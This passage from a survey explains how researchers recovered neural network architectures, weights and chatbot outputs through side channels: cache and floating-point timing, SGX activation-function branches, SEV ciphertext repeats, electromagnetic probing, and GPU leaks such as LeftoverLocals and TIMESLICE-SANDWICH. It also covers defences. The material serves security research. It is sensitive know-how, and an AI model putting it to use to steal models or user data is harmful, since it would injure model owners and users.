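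Real software does not always meet these conditions. In *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks*, Wang, Hafiz and colleagues inferred from cache behaviour which label a network had given to its input. This was possible only because some of the program's memory use depended on the values it was processing. The label describes one user's input rather than the weights, but researchers have also recovered weights from programs whose memory use depended on values in this way.

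### Hiding the layers

A developer who wants to keep an architecture secret can add noise. Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network alongside ResNet50, so that the observer saw calls to the framework's functions from both and could not separate them. The total error in the observer's counts rose from 2.9 to between 1,282 and 2,211, depending on the decoy. ResNet50 took 33% to 47% longer to run. They also split the shortcut connections in ResNet50's first three blocks into several paths, from which the program chose at random. This slowed the network by about as much but raised the error only to about 29.

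Yan and colleagues considered changing the arithmetic libraries, but multiplying matrices without dividing them into blocks would make very poor use of the cache. They thought partitioning the last-level cache was more practical, and some Intel processors already allow it.

### What an architecture is worth to a thief

All the well-known networks in these experiments were public, so an attacker who discovers that a company runs ResNet50 has only identified an architecture that anyone can download. The attacks could therefore be seen as having little practical value.

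Some architectures, however, are hard to find. In neural architecture search, a program proposes a network, trains it, measures its accuracy and uses the result to propose the next. *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* describes this search as computationally demanding and gives the example of EfficientNet, which at the time had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with no more weights than a conventional ResNet. Someone who steals such a design doesn't have to train all the rejected ones.

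Yan and colleagues put more emphasis on how knowing the architecture helps other attacks. In model extraction, a thief sends the victim's network many inputs, records the answers, and trains a copy to give the same ones. A thief who doesn't know the architecture may have to train a copy for each candidate. Training each copy for two days on a GPU rented at $3 an hour, the researchers estimated, would cost about $2,000 for all 16 VGG-16 candidates and about $74,000 for all 512 ResNet-50 candidates. It would cost over $884,000 for the 6,144 candidates that remained when ResNet-50 ran on MKL.

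These savings matter only when training is cheap. Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates of more than $100 million for training large language models such as GPT-4. A thief who learned the exact architecture of such a model would not have to guess it, but would still lack the trained weights.

Knowing a network's architecture also helps an attacker who wants to fool it rather than copy it. In an evasion attack, the attacker makes small changes to an input so that the network misclassifies it, usually after working them out on a substitute network. Park and colleagues measured the benefit on two small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Images prepared on a substitute with the recovered architecture fooled the first network 57.8% of the time, compared with 34% for the best of the other substitutes. For the second network, the figures were 83.4% and 46.3%. The other substitutes still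 succeeded fairly often, so the attack does not require knowing the architecture. The researchers used one public dataset, whereas the training data of a commercial model is often secret.

Knowing the architecture can lead an attacker to most of the weights if the developer started from a published network. Many developers keep such a network's early layers unchanged and retrain only the last few on their own data. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who identifies the published network can download the weights of the unchanged layers, which were already public. An attacker who also has some of the developer's data could then train replacements for the remaining layers, but these would only approximate the developer's versions.

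## 2020 to 2026: the cases in which weights were recovered

Dense arithmetic hides a network's weights from an observer who sees only which addresses a program reads. Since 2020, researchers have still recovered weights, or working substitutes for them, by finding places where real software or hardware handles some numbers differently from others. None of these attacks relied on cache timing alone. Many targeted tiny networks, and in the most successful attacks, the attacker controlled the operating system or the hypervisor.

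### Multiplications that slow down

A processor stores a 32-bit floating-point number as a number between 1 and 2 multiplied by a power of two, much like scientific notation. The smallest power available in this normal form is 2⁻¹²⁶. Values closer to zero, known as subnormal numbers, need a special format that some processors handle slowly. *BlackJack* (2023), which presents a defence for small devices, reports that on one x86 system, multiplying two normal numbers took 10 cycles if the result was normal and 124 if it was subnormal.

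Gongye, Fei and Wahl used this difference in 2020 to recover weights. The attacker feeds the network smaller and smaller inputs until a multiplication suddenly slows down. For example, if the slowdown starts just as the input falls below 2⁻¹²⁵, the product of input and weight must have fallen below 2⁻¹²⁶. The size of the weight is therefore 2⁻¹²⁶ / 2⁻¹²⁵, or 0.5. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can repeat the process on the next.

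Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* that Gongye and co-authors did not say whether their attack works on the libraries developers use. They also note that Gongye and co-authors assumed the attacker could time each layer precisely, either by analysing cache accesses or by inspecting the chip's power measurements. The attack fails if multiplications happen in a different order on each run, which is how *BlackJack* defends against it.

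Other early recoveries also depended on quirks of floating-point arithmetic. Alder and co-authors showed in 2020 that an attacker who controls the settings of a processor's floating-point unit could recover weights from inside an Intel SGX enclave. They tested the attack on a toy network with custom code. *Leaky Nets* (2021) describes recovering weights from a small microcontroller on which the time to multiply two numbers depends on their digits and the time to compute ReLU depends on its input.

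### Zeros that save time

Intel's recent server processors contain a unit for multiplying matrices called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, confirmed that the subnormal attack does not work on AMX, but found another leak, because the unit works faster when the numbers include zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when none of the numbers in the matrix were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were.

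An attacker can use differences in response time to find out which weights are zero. The calculation takes slightly longer with a non-zero input than with a zero input, unless the weight for that input is zero, in which case changing the input makes no difference. The attacker sends many random combinations of zero and non-zero inputs, times the responses and works out which inputs affect the time.

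An unprivileged program on the same server can carry out this attack through the model's normal interface, without sharing a cache with the victim or seeing the model's answers. Dizani and colleagues took 50 minutes to find every zero among 64 weights. They argue that an SGX enclave would not help, because it does not change how long AMX operations take.

The attack still fell far short of stealing a model. It revealed only whether each weight in a single-layer victim was zero, at 76.8 weights an hour. Even if that rate held for a network with many layers, which the researchers did not test, checking the 3.5 million weights of MobileNetV2 would take more than five years.

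Intel confirmed the findings, which the researchers had reported in May 2024. The timing difference was large enough to measure only when AMX had been idle for a while, a condition that the later GateBleed attack also exploits. Keeping the unit active would hide the difference but, according to Dizani and colleagues, would use 2.59% to 12.33% more power.

### A branch in the activation function

Spielman and colleagues came closest to reading a protected network's weights directly. Their attack recovered all the weights in the first layer of a small network inside an SGX enclave. It exploited the activation function, the step that follows the multiplications in each layer.

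A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a bias, a constant also learned in training. It then applies an activation function to the sum. Sigmoid, a common choice, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Sigmoid and several similar functions use the exponential *e*ˣ, which programs usually calculate with a standard mathematics library.

Such libraries use shortcuts for speed. If *x* is above about 88.7, *e*ˣ is too large for a 32-bit number, so the function stops early and returns infinity or an error value. It also stops early if *x* is below about −104, because *e*ˣ is then too close to zero to store. The version in Intel's library for SGX has 11 cases of this kind. Many of these cases run different numbers of instructions, so an observer who can count instructions learns which range the neuron's sum falls in.

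An attacker who can choose the inputs can turn these ranges into exact values. Suppose a neuron has one input, a weight *w* and a bias *b*. The attacker raises the input and finds that the function starts to stop early at 177.2. Lowering the input produces the other early stop at −208.2. The neuron's sum must have been 88.7 at one point and −104 at the other:

177.2*w* + *b* = 88.7

−208.2*w* + *b* = −104

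Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.4*w* = 192.7, so *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so the attacker needs 12 equations. The attacker finds each switching point through a series of guesses, each halving the range where it could be.

### Why this is a controlled channel

SGX hides an enclave's data from the operating system but leaves the operating system in charge of the enclave's 4-kilobyte memory pages. The operating system can mark a page as unavailable. When the enclave next uses that page, the processor stops the enclave and reports the page to the operating system so that it can make the page available again. Xu, Cui and Peinado showed in 2015 that a hostile operating system could trace an enclave's activity from these reports, and called this a controlled channel.

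Spielman and colleagues needed more than page reports, because an enclave that has used a page once can usually keep using it without another report. A short function that fits on one page therefore looks the same whichever case it follows. They used SGX-Step, an open-source research tool that interrupts an enclave after every instruction, to count the instructions that the enclave ran on each page. They could tell from the counts which case each neuron's activation function had followed.

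A cache attacker has to infer the victim's activity from delays that other programs can also cause. In a controlled channel, the processor reports to the operating system which page the enclave is using, so the attacker needs no clock, does not compete with the victim for cache space, and gets a record free of noise. A page is 64 times the size of a cache line, but the exact instruction counts make up for the lost detail.

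The attack also requires much more control over the machine than Prime+Probe, which an app or another cloud customer could use. Only the operating system or hypervisor manages pages. That limits who can carry out the attack, but the weakness still matters for SGX, whose purpose is to protect a program from a hostile operating system.

### Recovering 1,200 parameters

The main victim was a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer has 100 neurons, so it has 1,100 weights and 100 biases. The researchers ran the network in a version of TensorFlow meant for microcontrollers, which is easier to fit into an enclave than the full framework. They assumed the attacker had full control of the operating system, knew the program and the network's architecture, and could send any numbers as inputs. The attacker did not need to see the network's outputs.

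Accuracy depended on how many guesses the attacker made for each switching point.

| Guesses per switching point | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27% | 15,604% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 55 | 0.04% | 15% |

(The paper gives these errors without units. The percentages here assume that they are fractions of the true value, which fits its statement that the average error after 20 guesses was below 1%.)

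Some errors were much larger than the average. After 20 guesses, at least one parameter was still several times too large or too small. Spielman and colleagues suspect that rounding errors spoil the equations for some neurons, particularly those with very small weights. Adding three spare equations for each neuron reduced the largest error by 28% in a test with 25 guesses.

Each guess requires one run of the network, so making 20 guesses for each of 1,200 parameters takes 24,000 runs, plus a short calibration. A sample log in the paper records 1,439 runs in just under 16 minutes. At that pace, 24,000 runs would take nearly four and a half hours.

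The researchers compare their 20 runs per parameter with about 100 for a well-known model extraction attack by Tramèr and co-authors, but the two attacks have different requirements. Tramèr's attack needs the victim's output probabilities but no access to the victim's machine. It also targets networks that sort inputs into categories, whereas the insurance network predicts a number.

### The obstacle in deeper layers

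Spielman and colleagues did not attack the later layers of the insurance network, which hold about 1,000 more parameters. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, so an attacker cannot set them directly. The attacker has to work backwards through the recovered first layer to find the network inputs that would produce the desired values.

Sometimes no such inputs exist. A sigmoid neuron outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, so a second-layer neuron with weights of ordinary size will never reach a sum of 88.7. The exponential function has six other switching points between about −1.04 and 1.04, which smaller sums can reach. But most of the function's cases are symmetrical around zero, so an attacker cannot tell from them whether a sum was positive or negative.

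The researchers tried this on an even smaller network, trained to multiply two numbers, with four sigmoid neurons in its first layer and eight in its second. They recovered the first layer with an average error of 0.2% after 25 guesses. For the first neuron in the second layer, they found 35 combinations of inputs that reached a switching point, far more than they needed for its five unknowns, but they could not solve the equations without the signs. The test produced a set of constraints on the weights, although the paper's abstract describes "partial recovery of parameters from deeper layers".

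They suggest that an attacker who can also see the network's outputs might keep the recovered first layer fixed and train the remaining layers to imitate the victim network. They leave this for future work, along with attacks on convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network used in large language models.

### Other frameworks and other enclaves

Spielman and colleagues also checked how common such branches are. In the microcontroller version of TensorFlow, the exponential, sigmoid and softmax functions all leaked. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is a standard part of language models. In PyTorch, the other leading framework, the sigmoid leaked. The full version of TensorFlow passed all four of their tests.

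ReLU was safe in most cases because the compiler, with its usual settings, happened to translate the function into instructions without a branch. When the researchers turned optimisation off, the same source code produced a branch that revealed whether each sum was positive.

PyTorch's softmax was safe only on processors with vector instructions, which work on many numbers at once. An SGX enclave typically relies on the operating system to report whether the processor has these instructions. A hostile operating system could falsely report that they are missing, and PyTorch would then run a leaky version of softmax.

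Spielman and colleagues tested their method only on SGX, but they expect it to work on AMD SEV and Intel TDX, which both protect whole virtual machines, because others have shown that a hypervisor can interrupt such machines after single instructions and track which memory pages they access. Park and colleagues add that similar interruptions are possible in TrustZone, where Ryan had used them against Qualcomm's keystore. Spielman and colleagues also think that a very precise cache attack might observe the same branches in an ordinary cloud server, with more noise. If so, cache timing could reveal weights there, but they did not try it.

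### Ciphertexts that repeat

*HyperTheft*, which Yuan, Liu and colleagues presented in October 2024, took a different approach to a model inside AMD SEV. SEV keeps the hypervisor from decrypting a virtual machine's memory, but on the versions they studied, the hypervisor could still read the encrypted data, or ciphertext.

The encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext. The processor calculates a mask *m* from the address and stores the value *v* as

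*c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*

where *P* is the encryption step and ⊕ is XOR. If the program writes to an address and the ciphertext there does not change, the hypervisor knows that the new value equals the old one, although it does not know what the value is.

The leak comes from the activations, which the program keeps overwriting during inference. It does not rewrite the weights, so their ciphertexts reveal nothing. Two floating-point results rarely match by chance, but activation functions make matches common. If a neuron's sum is −3 and the next sum is −0.5, ReLU turns both into zero. When the program writes these zeros to the same address, the ciphertext repeats. The pattern of repeats therefore depends on the weights and the input.

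This pattern contains too little information to calculate each weight, and a few wrong weights can make a network useless. Yuan and colleagues therefore aimed for a substitute that does the same job with different weights. They trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to turn a record of repeated ciphertexts into a full set of weights for a new model. It learned from networks they had trained on other tasks with the same kind of input, such as distinguishing other pairs of handwritten digits. This took about seven and a half hours on one gaming GPU.

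The attacker has to control the hypervisor or read the ciphertexts with physical equipment, but needs to know only what kind of input the victim's network takes and whether it predicts a category or a number. The attacker sends no queries and records one run of a network with two categories, or at least ten runs of a network with ten categories.

| Victim and task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
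|---|---|---|
| ResNet, two kinds of digit | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| ResNet, two kinds of everyday photo | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ResNet, ten kinds of photo, shallow substitute | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ResNet, ten kinds of photo, 21 shallow substitutes voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two categories and 10% with ten, so the substitutes reproduced much of the victims' ability. The paper's headline range of 77% to 97% omits its weakest result, in the third row. The tests were also easier than real uses of these networks, since ResNet usually distinguishes 1,000 categories of photo.

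Much of the evidence comes from simulation. The tool for recording ciphertexts in enough detail did not work with the latest SEV firmware, so the researchers simulated its output for every network placed entirely inside the protected environment. They report that the simulated and real records were identical for programs that ran with both. For a larger network, the Vision Transformer, they used a working tool but assumed that only certain layers were protected and the attacker already had the rest.

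Even imperfect generated weights could reduce the number of queries an attacker needed. A copy that started from them matched the victim model's accuracy after the attacker had queried the victim with about 15% as many examples as its owner had used in training, while a copy trained from scratch needed at least 80%.

Park and colleagues note that an update to the processor's microcode, its built-in control software, can block HyperTheft's method of reading ciphertexts. Intel TDX returns zeros when outside software tries to read encrypted memory. Neither measure stops someone who taps the wires between the processor and its DRAM. Yuan and colleagues suggest having software add a little random noise to each activation before writing it to memory, so that values rarely repeat. They expect networks to tolerate the noise but did not test this.

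### How the recoveries compare

The three most recent software attacks differ in what they demand of the attacker and in what they deliver.

| | Activation-function attack | HyperTheft | THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | controls the operating system | controls the hypervisor | runs an ordinary program on the server |
| Attacker chooses the inputs | yes | no | yes |
| Victim | first layer with 1,200 parameters | image networks such as ResNet | one layer, 64 weights |
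| What the attacker gets | weights and biases | substitute weights | positions of zeros |
| Accuracy | average error of 0.8% | substitute right 68–97% of the time | no errors |
| Effort | about 24,000 runs | 1 to 10 runs | 50 minutes of queries |

No attack in the table recovered the original weights of a realistic network, although one targeted such networks. The attack that recovered individual weights worked on the smallest part of a network worth stealing.

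Attacks rarely recover weights. Of the eight that Park and colleagues compared, six, including their own, recovered only an architecture, and HyperTheft recovered a network's function. Only the attack by Zhang, Ding and Fei (2023) recovered parameters, which it took from SGX using power readings that Intel processors make available to software. It worked only on networks with ReLU, and Intel has since obscured the readings on machines where SGX is on. The comparison does not include THOR or the activation-function attack.

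Attacks on weights often assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, as Spielman and colleagues did. Keeping the architecture secret would make such attacks harder, but an enclave cannot guarantee that secrecy. Park and colleagues recovered the correct number of layers for every network they tested inside SGX, 100 for each of three frameworks. They were less successful with some settings, such as the size of certain pooling layers (which shrink an image), which they identified in only 58% to 72% of cases.

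### Who has to prevent the leaks

Intel's position resembles Arm's. According to Spielman and colleagues, Intel does not guarantee that SGX will stop side channels based on timing or memory accesses, and it expects developers to keep sensitive code's memory accesses from depending on secrets.

This is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to run a model. An enclave developer may write a few hundred lines of code, but that code calls a framework, which calls a mathematics library, and a compiler translates all of it. A branch that depends on a secret can enter at any of these stages. Cryptographers have spent years removing such branches from their libraries, and Spielman and colleagues argue that machine-learning libraries now need the same work.

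A data-oblivious activation function would run the same instructions for every number. For ReLU, the program can select either the sum or zero with an instruction that does not branch. For the exponential function, it would have to do the full calculation even when the answer is too large or too small, then replace the result if necessary.

Spielman and colleagues did not measure how much this would slow a network down. Their survey suggests that the slowdown could be small, because the fastest libraries already avoid branches, which interfere with vector instructions. Activation functions also account for little of the work. The first layer of the insurance network performs 11 multiplications for each activation function, and larger layers have a higher ratio. Dizani and colleagues, however, consider constant-time programming often unsuitable for AI, where developers put speed first. They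 also warn that disguising the weights with random values during the calculation would take more time and power.

Removing branches would not stop every leak. Even when a program runs exactly the same instructions, AMX works faster on zeros and some processors slow down on subnormal numbers. Removing branches would not hide the architecture either. Park and colleagues recognise each function by the timing of a long series of instructions, so they expect little protection from rewriting individual branches.

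Intel also offers a defence called AEX-Notify, which alerts an enclave after an interruption and lets it load the pages it needs before it continues. This prevents an attacker from counting single instructions. Spielman and colleagues point out that it works only on recent processors and that developers have to switch it on. AEX-Notify also does not stop an operating system from seeing which pages an enclave uses. Intel's development kit supports it, but Park and colleagues list seven other popular enclave frameworks that do not yet support it.

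A model's owner can make the activation-function attack harder without changing any library. The attacker sends extremely large inputs, so scaling every input to a fixed range first would block the fast search. Limiting the number of queries would slow the attack. Spielman and colleagues consider these measures useful additions but do not think a model's security should depend on them.

### Measuring the chip from outside

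Data-oblivious code does not stop an attacker who measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation, because both vary slightly with the numbers the chip processes. To recover a weight, the attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records the signal each time. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how the signal should vary from one input to the next. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably correct.

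*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic signals to recover parameters from real-world image networks on NVIDIA Jetson devices, which are small computers with a built-in GPU. A GPU calculates a convolution as a series of partial sums, and each sum reveals one or a few parameters. The attacker needs unrestricted physical access to the device, which is realistic for a product that customers take home but much less so for a server in a guarded data centre.

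The BarraCUDA attack targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *Kraken* to Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the matrix arithmetic in large models. With a probe close to a Jetson's chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They needed at most a few hundred thousand recordings, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. Each result in the first layer depended on four weights, so they set three inputs to zero to study one weight at a time.

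The researchers also placed an antenna a metre away from an RTX 4090 graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They assumed the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight, and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one of the three matrices they tested, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The signal carries some information about the weights even at that distance, but the researchers say that exploiting it is not yet practical.

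Research on physical attacks on weights continues. *Guess My Weight* (2026) presents a method for recovering a 32-bit weight exactly by first studying how a device's signals vary with known values. According to the subtitle of *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), extracting weights through power analysis is "harder than you think". Owners can also protect weights with metal shielding, which according to the *Kraken* paper would stop measurements from a distance but not an attacker who can open the device.

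## 2018 to 2026: GPUs shared by several programs

An attacker can observe a GPU without a probe or an antenna by running a program on it. Many GPUs serve several users, and each user's work can affect the speed of the others'. Since 2018, researchers have used these effects to infer the size of a network's layers and to identify a network from a list of known ones, but they have not recovered weights this way. The most direct leak of a model's data came from some GPUs' failure to clear a small memory between one user's work and the next, and exploiting it required no timing.

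### What programs on one GPU share

A GPU does many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA's RTX 3080 gaming card has 68 processing units called streaming multiprocessors, each running many threads, or separate sequences of instructions. A program sends work to the GPU as a series of functions called GPU kernels. One kernel might multiply two matrices, and a neural network usually needs at least one kernel for each layer.

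Each multiprocessor has its own L1 cache. All of them share the card's memory and an L2 cache, which holds 5 megabytes on the RTX 3080. They also share some of the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which cache address translations as they do on a CPU. A scheduler decides which program's kernels run next. Programs may also compete for the link to the CPU and for the units that compress video.

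The number of users on one GPU varies widely. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, reports 10 to 30 for virtual desktops, where each user works remotely on a computer in a data centre. It also reports that several dozen jobs may share the GPUs of a cluster that trains AI models.

### Taking turns or running side by side

By default, programs sharing an NVIDIA GPU take turns of a few milliseconds or less, which is called time slicing. Each program has the whole GPU during its turn, so an observer cannot compete with the victim for resources at the same time. The observer can still learn from what the victim leaves behind, such as evicted cache lines, and from how long the victim's turn lasted.

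NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time, which makes better use of the GPU when each program needs only part of it. MPS limits how many multiprocessors and how much memory each program can use, but Miao and colleagues point out that the programs still share the caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. An observer can therefore detect a slowdown as the victim causes it. MPS works only for programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computing on GPUs, so graphics programs still take turns with CUDA programs.

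Cloud companies can also divide a GPU among virtual machines.

| Arrangement | What runs at one time | What an observer may detect |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | one program | traces left in caches and TLBs, and the length of the victim's turn |
| MPS | several CUDA programs | competition for caches, memory bandwidth and other units as it happens |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU) | one virtual machine's programs | the same kinds of trace as with time slicing, although each machine has its own share of memory |
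| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | programs on separate parts of the GPU | much less, because each part has its own multiprocessors, cache and memory |

### 2018 and 2020: performance counters

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, presented what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks between two programs on a GPU. They doubted that Prime+Probe would work on a GPU because thousands of threads are active at once and the caches are small, so an observer could hardly tell which thread had caused an eviction.

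They also expected branches to reveal less on a GPU than on a CPU. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. If some threads in a group need one branch and the rest need the other, the whole group goes through both. A branch in ReLU that reveals the sign of a single number on a CPU would therefore usually reveal much less on a GPU.

The researchers instead used totals from the GPU's performance counters. A program could read only its own counts, but those counts changed when a victim used the same hardware. The spy program ran alongside a small neural network from a standard benchmark suite and recorded its own counters over 100 kernels.

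The network's input layer had between 64 and 65,536 neurons. The best classifier identified the size with an F-measure of 86.6%. This score, also called F1, combines how often the classifier is right when it predicts a given size with how often it recognizes layers of that size. The experiment inferred only the size of this one layer, although the researchers describe the result as recovering the network's internal structure.

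They reported the attack to NVIDIA, which planned a patch that would let administrators deny ordinary programs access to the counters. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, reports that NVIDIA then restricted the counters to privileged users. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had suggested a milder remedy, limiting how often programs could take readings or how precise the readings were. They tested it on a function that reports how much GPU memory is free, which had let them recognise websites from a browser's memory use. Rounding the function's output to the nearest 4 megabytes and limiting how often a program could call it cut the attack's precision to about 4%.

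In 2020 Wei and co-authors got around the restriction on counters in an attack called Leaky DNN. According to Kim and colleagues, Wei's team installed an older graphics driver, which lacked the restriction, in the attacker's virtual machine. The team then used the counters to infer layer settings of networks training in another virtual machine on the same GPU. The victims were two image-recognition networks, ZFNet and VGG16, and a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers. NVIDIA's restriction failed because it was part of the driver, and the attacker could choose which driver to install.

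### 2022 to 2024: caches on one GPU and on its neighbours

Large models often run on several GPUs in one server. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta and co-authors showed that an attacker on one GPU could target a victim on another GPU in the same server. They studied NVIDIA's DGX-1 server and worked out how its GPU caches were organised. SC Media's *Novel multi GPU targeted side channel attacks examined* reports that a program on one GPU could cause contention in another GPU's cache, and that the resulting record of memory activity let the researchers identify which application the victim was running.

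The connections between GPUs also leak information. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) presents early results on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Heavy traffic from one user slows another user's transfers, and an observer can use the delays to profile applications that run on several GPUs. *PAGE404* (2026) reports another break in GPU isolation, through the hardware that helps move pages of memory.

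*Invalidate+Compare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) made cache attacks within a single GPU more precise by doing without a clock. Timing is unreliable on a GPU because the chip keeps changing its speed. At full speed, an RTX 3080 takes about 530 clock cycles to read from its L2 cache. At roughly a quarter of that speed, a read that misses the cache takes about the same number of cycles, so an attacker cannot tell a hit from a miss by cycle count alone.

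Their method compares values, as Guanciale and colleagues did on TrustZone. Suppose the GPU's memory holds a 0, and the observer changes the value to 1 in the L2 cache. The cache copies the 1 to memory only when it evicts the line. After the victim's turn, the observer discards any cached copy without writing it to memory, then reads the value again. The result is 1 if the victim caused the line to be evicted, and 0 if the line stayed in the cache until the observer discarded it.

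A single line of this kind reveals little because an ordinary graphics program touches nearly every cache set in each turn. The researchers therefore counted how many of their lines the victim had evicted from each set. On three GPUs, they identified which of 50 websites a user was visiting with more than 98% average accuracy. On an RTX 3080, they also recognised 98.1% of the letters a user typed on an on-screen keyboard.

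They did not test a neural network. A large model would probably leave a less informative trace than a web page, because it would overwrite the cache many times in one turn. A GPU that reads 500 gigabytes a second from its memory can read 500 megabytes in a millisecond, 100 times the capacity of the RTX 3080's L2 cache.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. The hardware already emptied the L1 caches whenever a program's turn ended, but not the L2 cache. Zhang, Cai and colleagues suggest emptying L2 too. They expect the slowdown to be modest because turns last for milliseconds, but they did not measure it.

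### LeftoverLocals: activations left in memory

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) described a simpler failure on GPUs from several other companies. Each processing unit on a GPU has a small, fast working memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes, which many manufacturers call local memory. Unlike with a cache, the program controls what is stored there. On the affected GPUs, the hardware and drivers did not clear this memory when a kernel finished, so the next kernel could read the leftover data, even if the two kernels belonged to different users.

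The attacker reads the victim's actual data instead of inferring it from delays, so this is not a side channel. The attacker only needs to be able to run ordinary GPU programs on the same machine while the victim is using it. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card, one such program (a kernel) could collect about 5 megabytes. Over a single query to a language model with 7 billion weights, the total was 181 megabytes.

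The researchers used the leak to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model's last layer multiplies a list of activations by a large matrix of weights, which gives a score for every possible token. In the model they attacked, the matrix took up 128 megabytes, but the activations took up only 4 kilobytes and fitted into local memory, so the attacker could read all of them.

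The attacker still needed the matrix, which Sorensen and Khlaaf considered too large to steal in full. But the victim was running a public model, so the attacker could download the same weights. Multiplying the stolen activations by the downloaded matrix gave the victim's next token. The reconstructed answers had some repeated, missing and wrong words, such as "Facebook" in place of another name, but remained easy to follow.

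Parts of the weights leaked too. Libraries for matrix arithmetic copy blocks of weights into local memory, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could collect about 80 megabytes of them from one pass through the model. That is less than 2% of the model they used, which took up more than 4 gigabytes at about five bits per weight. They proposed using these fragments to recognise which public model the victim was running. They treated this as straightforward but did not report how often it would succeed.

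The researchers also made the demonstration easier by replacing one of the victim program's multiplication routines with their own, which kept the activations in local memory in a more convenient form. They say an attacker could get the same result from the original routine with more mathematics.

Sorensen and Khlaaf worked for the security company Trail of Bits, which coordinated the disclosure with the manufacturers. The table shows the situation as of 1 February 2024.

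| Company | Status |
|---|---|
| AMD | affected, and still considering how to fix the problem |
| Apple | affected; the A17 and M3 chips had fixes, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked in a January test |
| Qualcomm | affected; a firmware update fixed some devices |
| Imagination | some GPUs affected, according to Google; the company gave its customers a fix in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | both said that their GPUs were not affected |
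| Intel | did not reply; the researchers found no leak in their tests |

NVIDIA may have avoided the problem because earlier researchers had found similar leaks on its GPUs. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought it unlikely that the large cloud providers let customers share a GPU in a way that would allow the attack, but they could not confirm this. On phones, they usually could not keep a spy app running on the GPU while another app was in the foreground.

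The remedy is to clear local memory after every kernel, before another program's kernel can start. One open-source driver for AMD cards already cleared it, but used a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel could run before it. Developers can also make each of their kernels erase its data before it ends. This is difficult in practice because most AI programs rely on libraries whose kernels the developer did not write.

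### TIMESLICE-SANDWICH: measuring the victim's turn

In 2026 Kim and colleagues showed that time slicing itself reveals what a victim is doing. Their attack works without performance counters or cache contention.

Suppose a GPU limits every turn to 2 milliseconds, and a spy gives it a task that only counts and needs 3 milliseconds to run. The task runs for 2 milliseconds, waits while the victim has its turn, then runs for 1 more millisecond. If the task takes 4.5 milliseconds from start to finish, the victim's turn must have lasted 1.5 milliseconds. The attack is named for the way the spy's two turns enclose the victim's.

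A victim's turn can end early if its kernels finish before the limit. Networks with different layers launch kernels of different lengths, so each network produces its own sequence of long and short turns. The sequence repeats throughout training because the network processes each batch of examples the same way.

Kim and colleagues recorded these sequences for 20 well-known image-recognition networks, including versions of VGG and ResNet, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They then ran the attack on three NVIDIA gaming cards while a victim trained one of the 20 networks on 4,000 images. The average F1 score was 94.4%, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

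Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. The researchers ran one, two or three copies of an unrelated program while collecting their training examples and during the attack.

| Other programs running | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 94.4% on average |
| The same number in both stages | 85.9% on average |
| A different number in each stage | 67.7% on average, 50.2% at worst |

The worst result came from a classifier trained with one extra program and tested with three. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker could use NVIDIA's monitoring tool to see how busy the GPU is and choose a suitable classifier, but they did not test this. A shared server whose load keeps changing would probably be a harder target than their test machines.

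Restricting counters or dividing the cache would not stop the attack. NVIDIA could take precise timing functions away from ordinary programs, but an attacker might find another clock. A more thorough defence would give every program turns of the same fixed length, even if it had too little work to fill them. NVIDIA told the researchers that such leaks are hard to remove without a large loss of speed. It advised users with very sensitive work to keep untrusted programs off the same GPU by using MIG or its confidential computing features.

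Programs that run on a GPU at the same time leak similar information. *TEXAS*, Motta's 2026 master's thesis, used two spy kernels that slow down when a victim competes for particular memory-handling units. The attack covered 30 workloads, including transformers and image-generating diffusion models. It identified the general type of workload with F1 scores above 0.90. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.63, for models with similar structures, to 0.96. The classifier needed new training data for each type of GPU.

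### A leak between virtual machines

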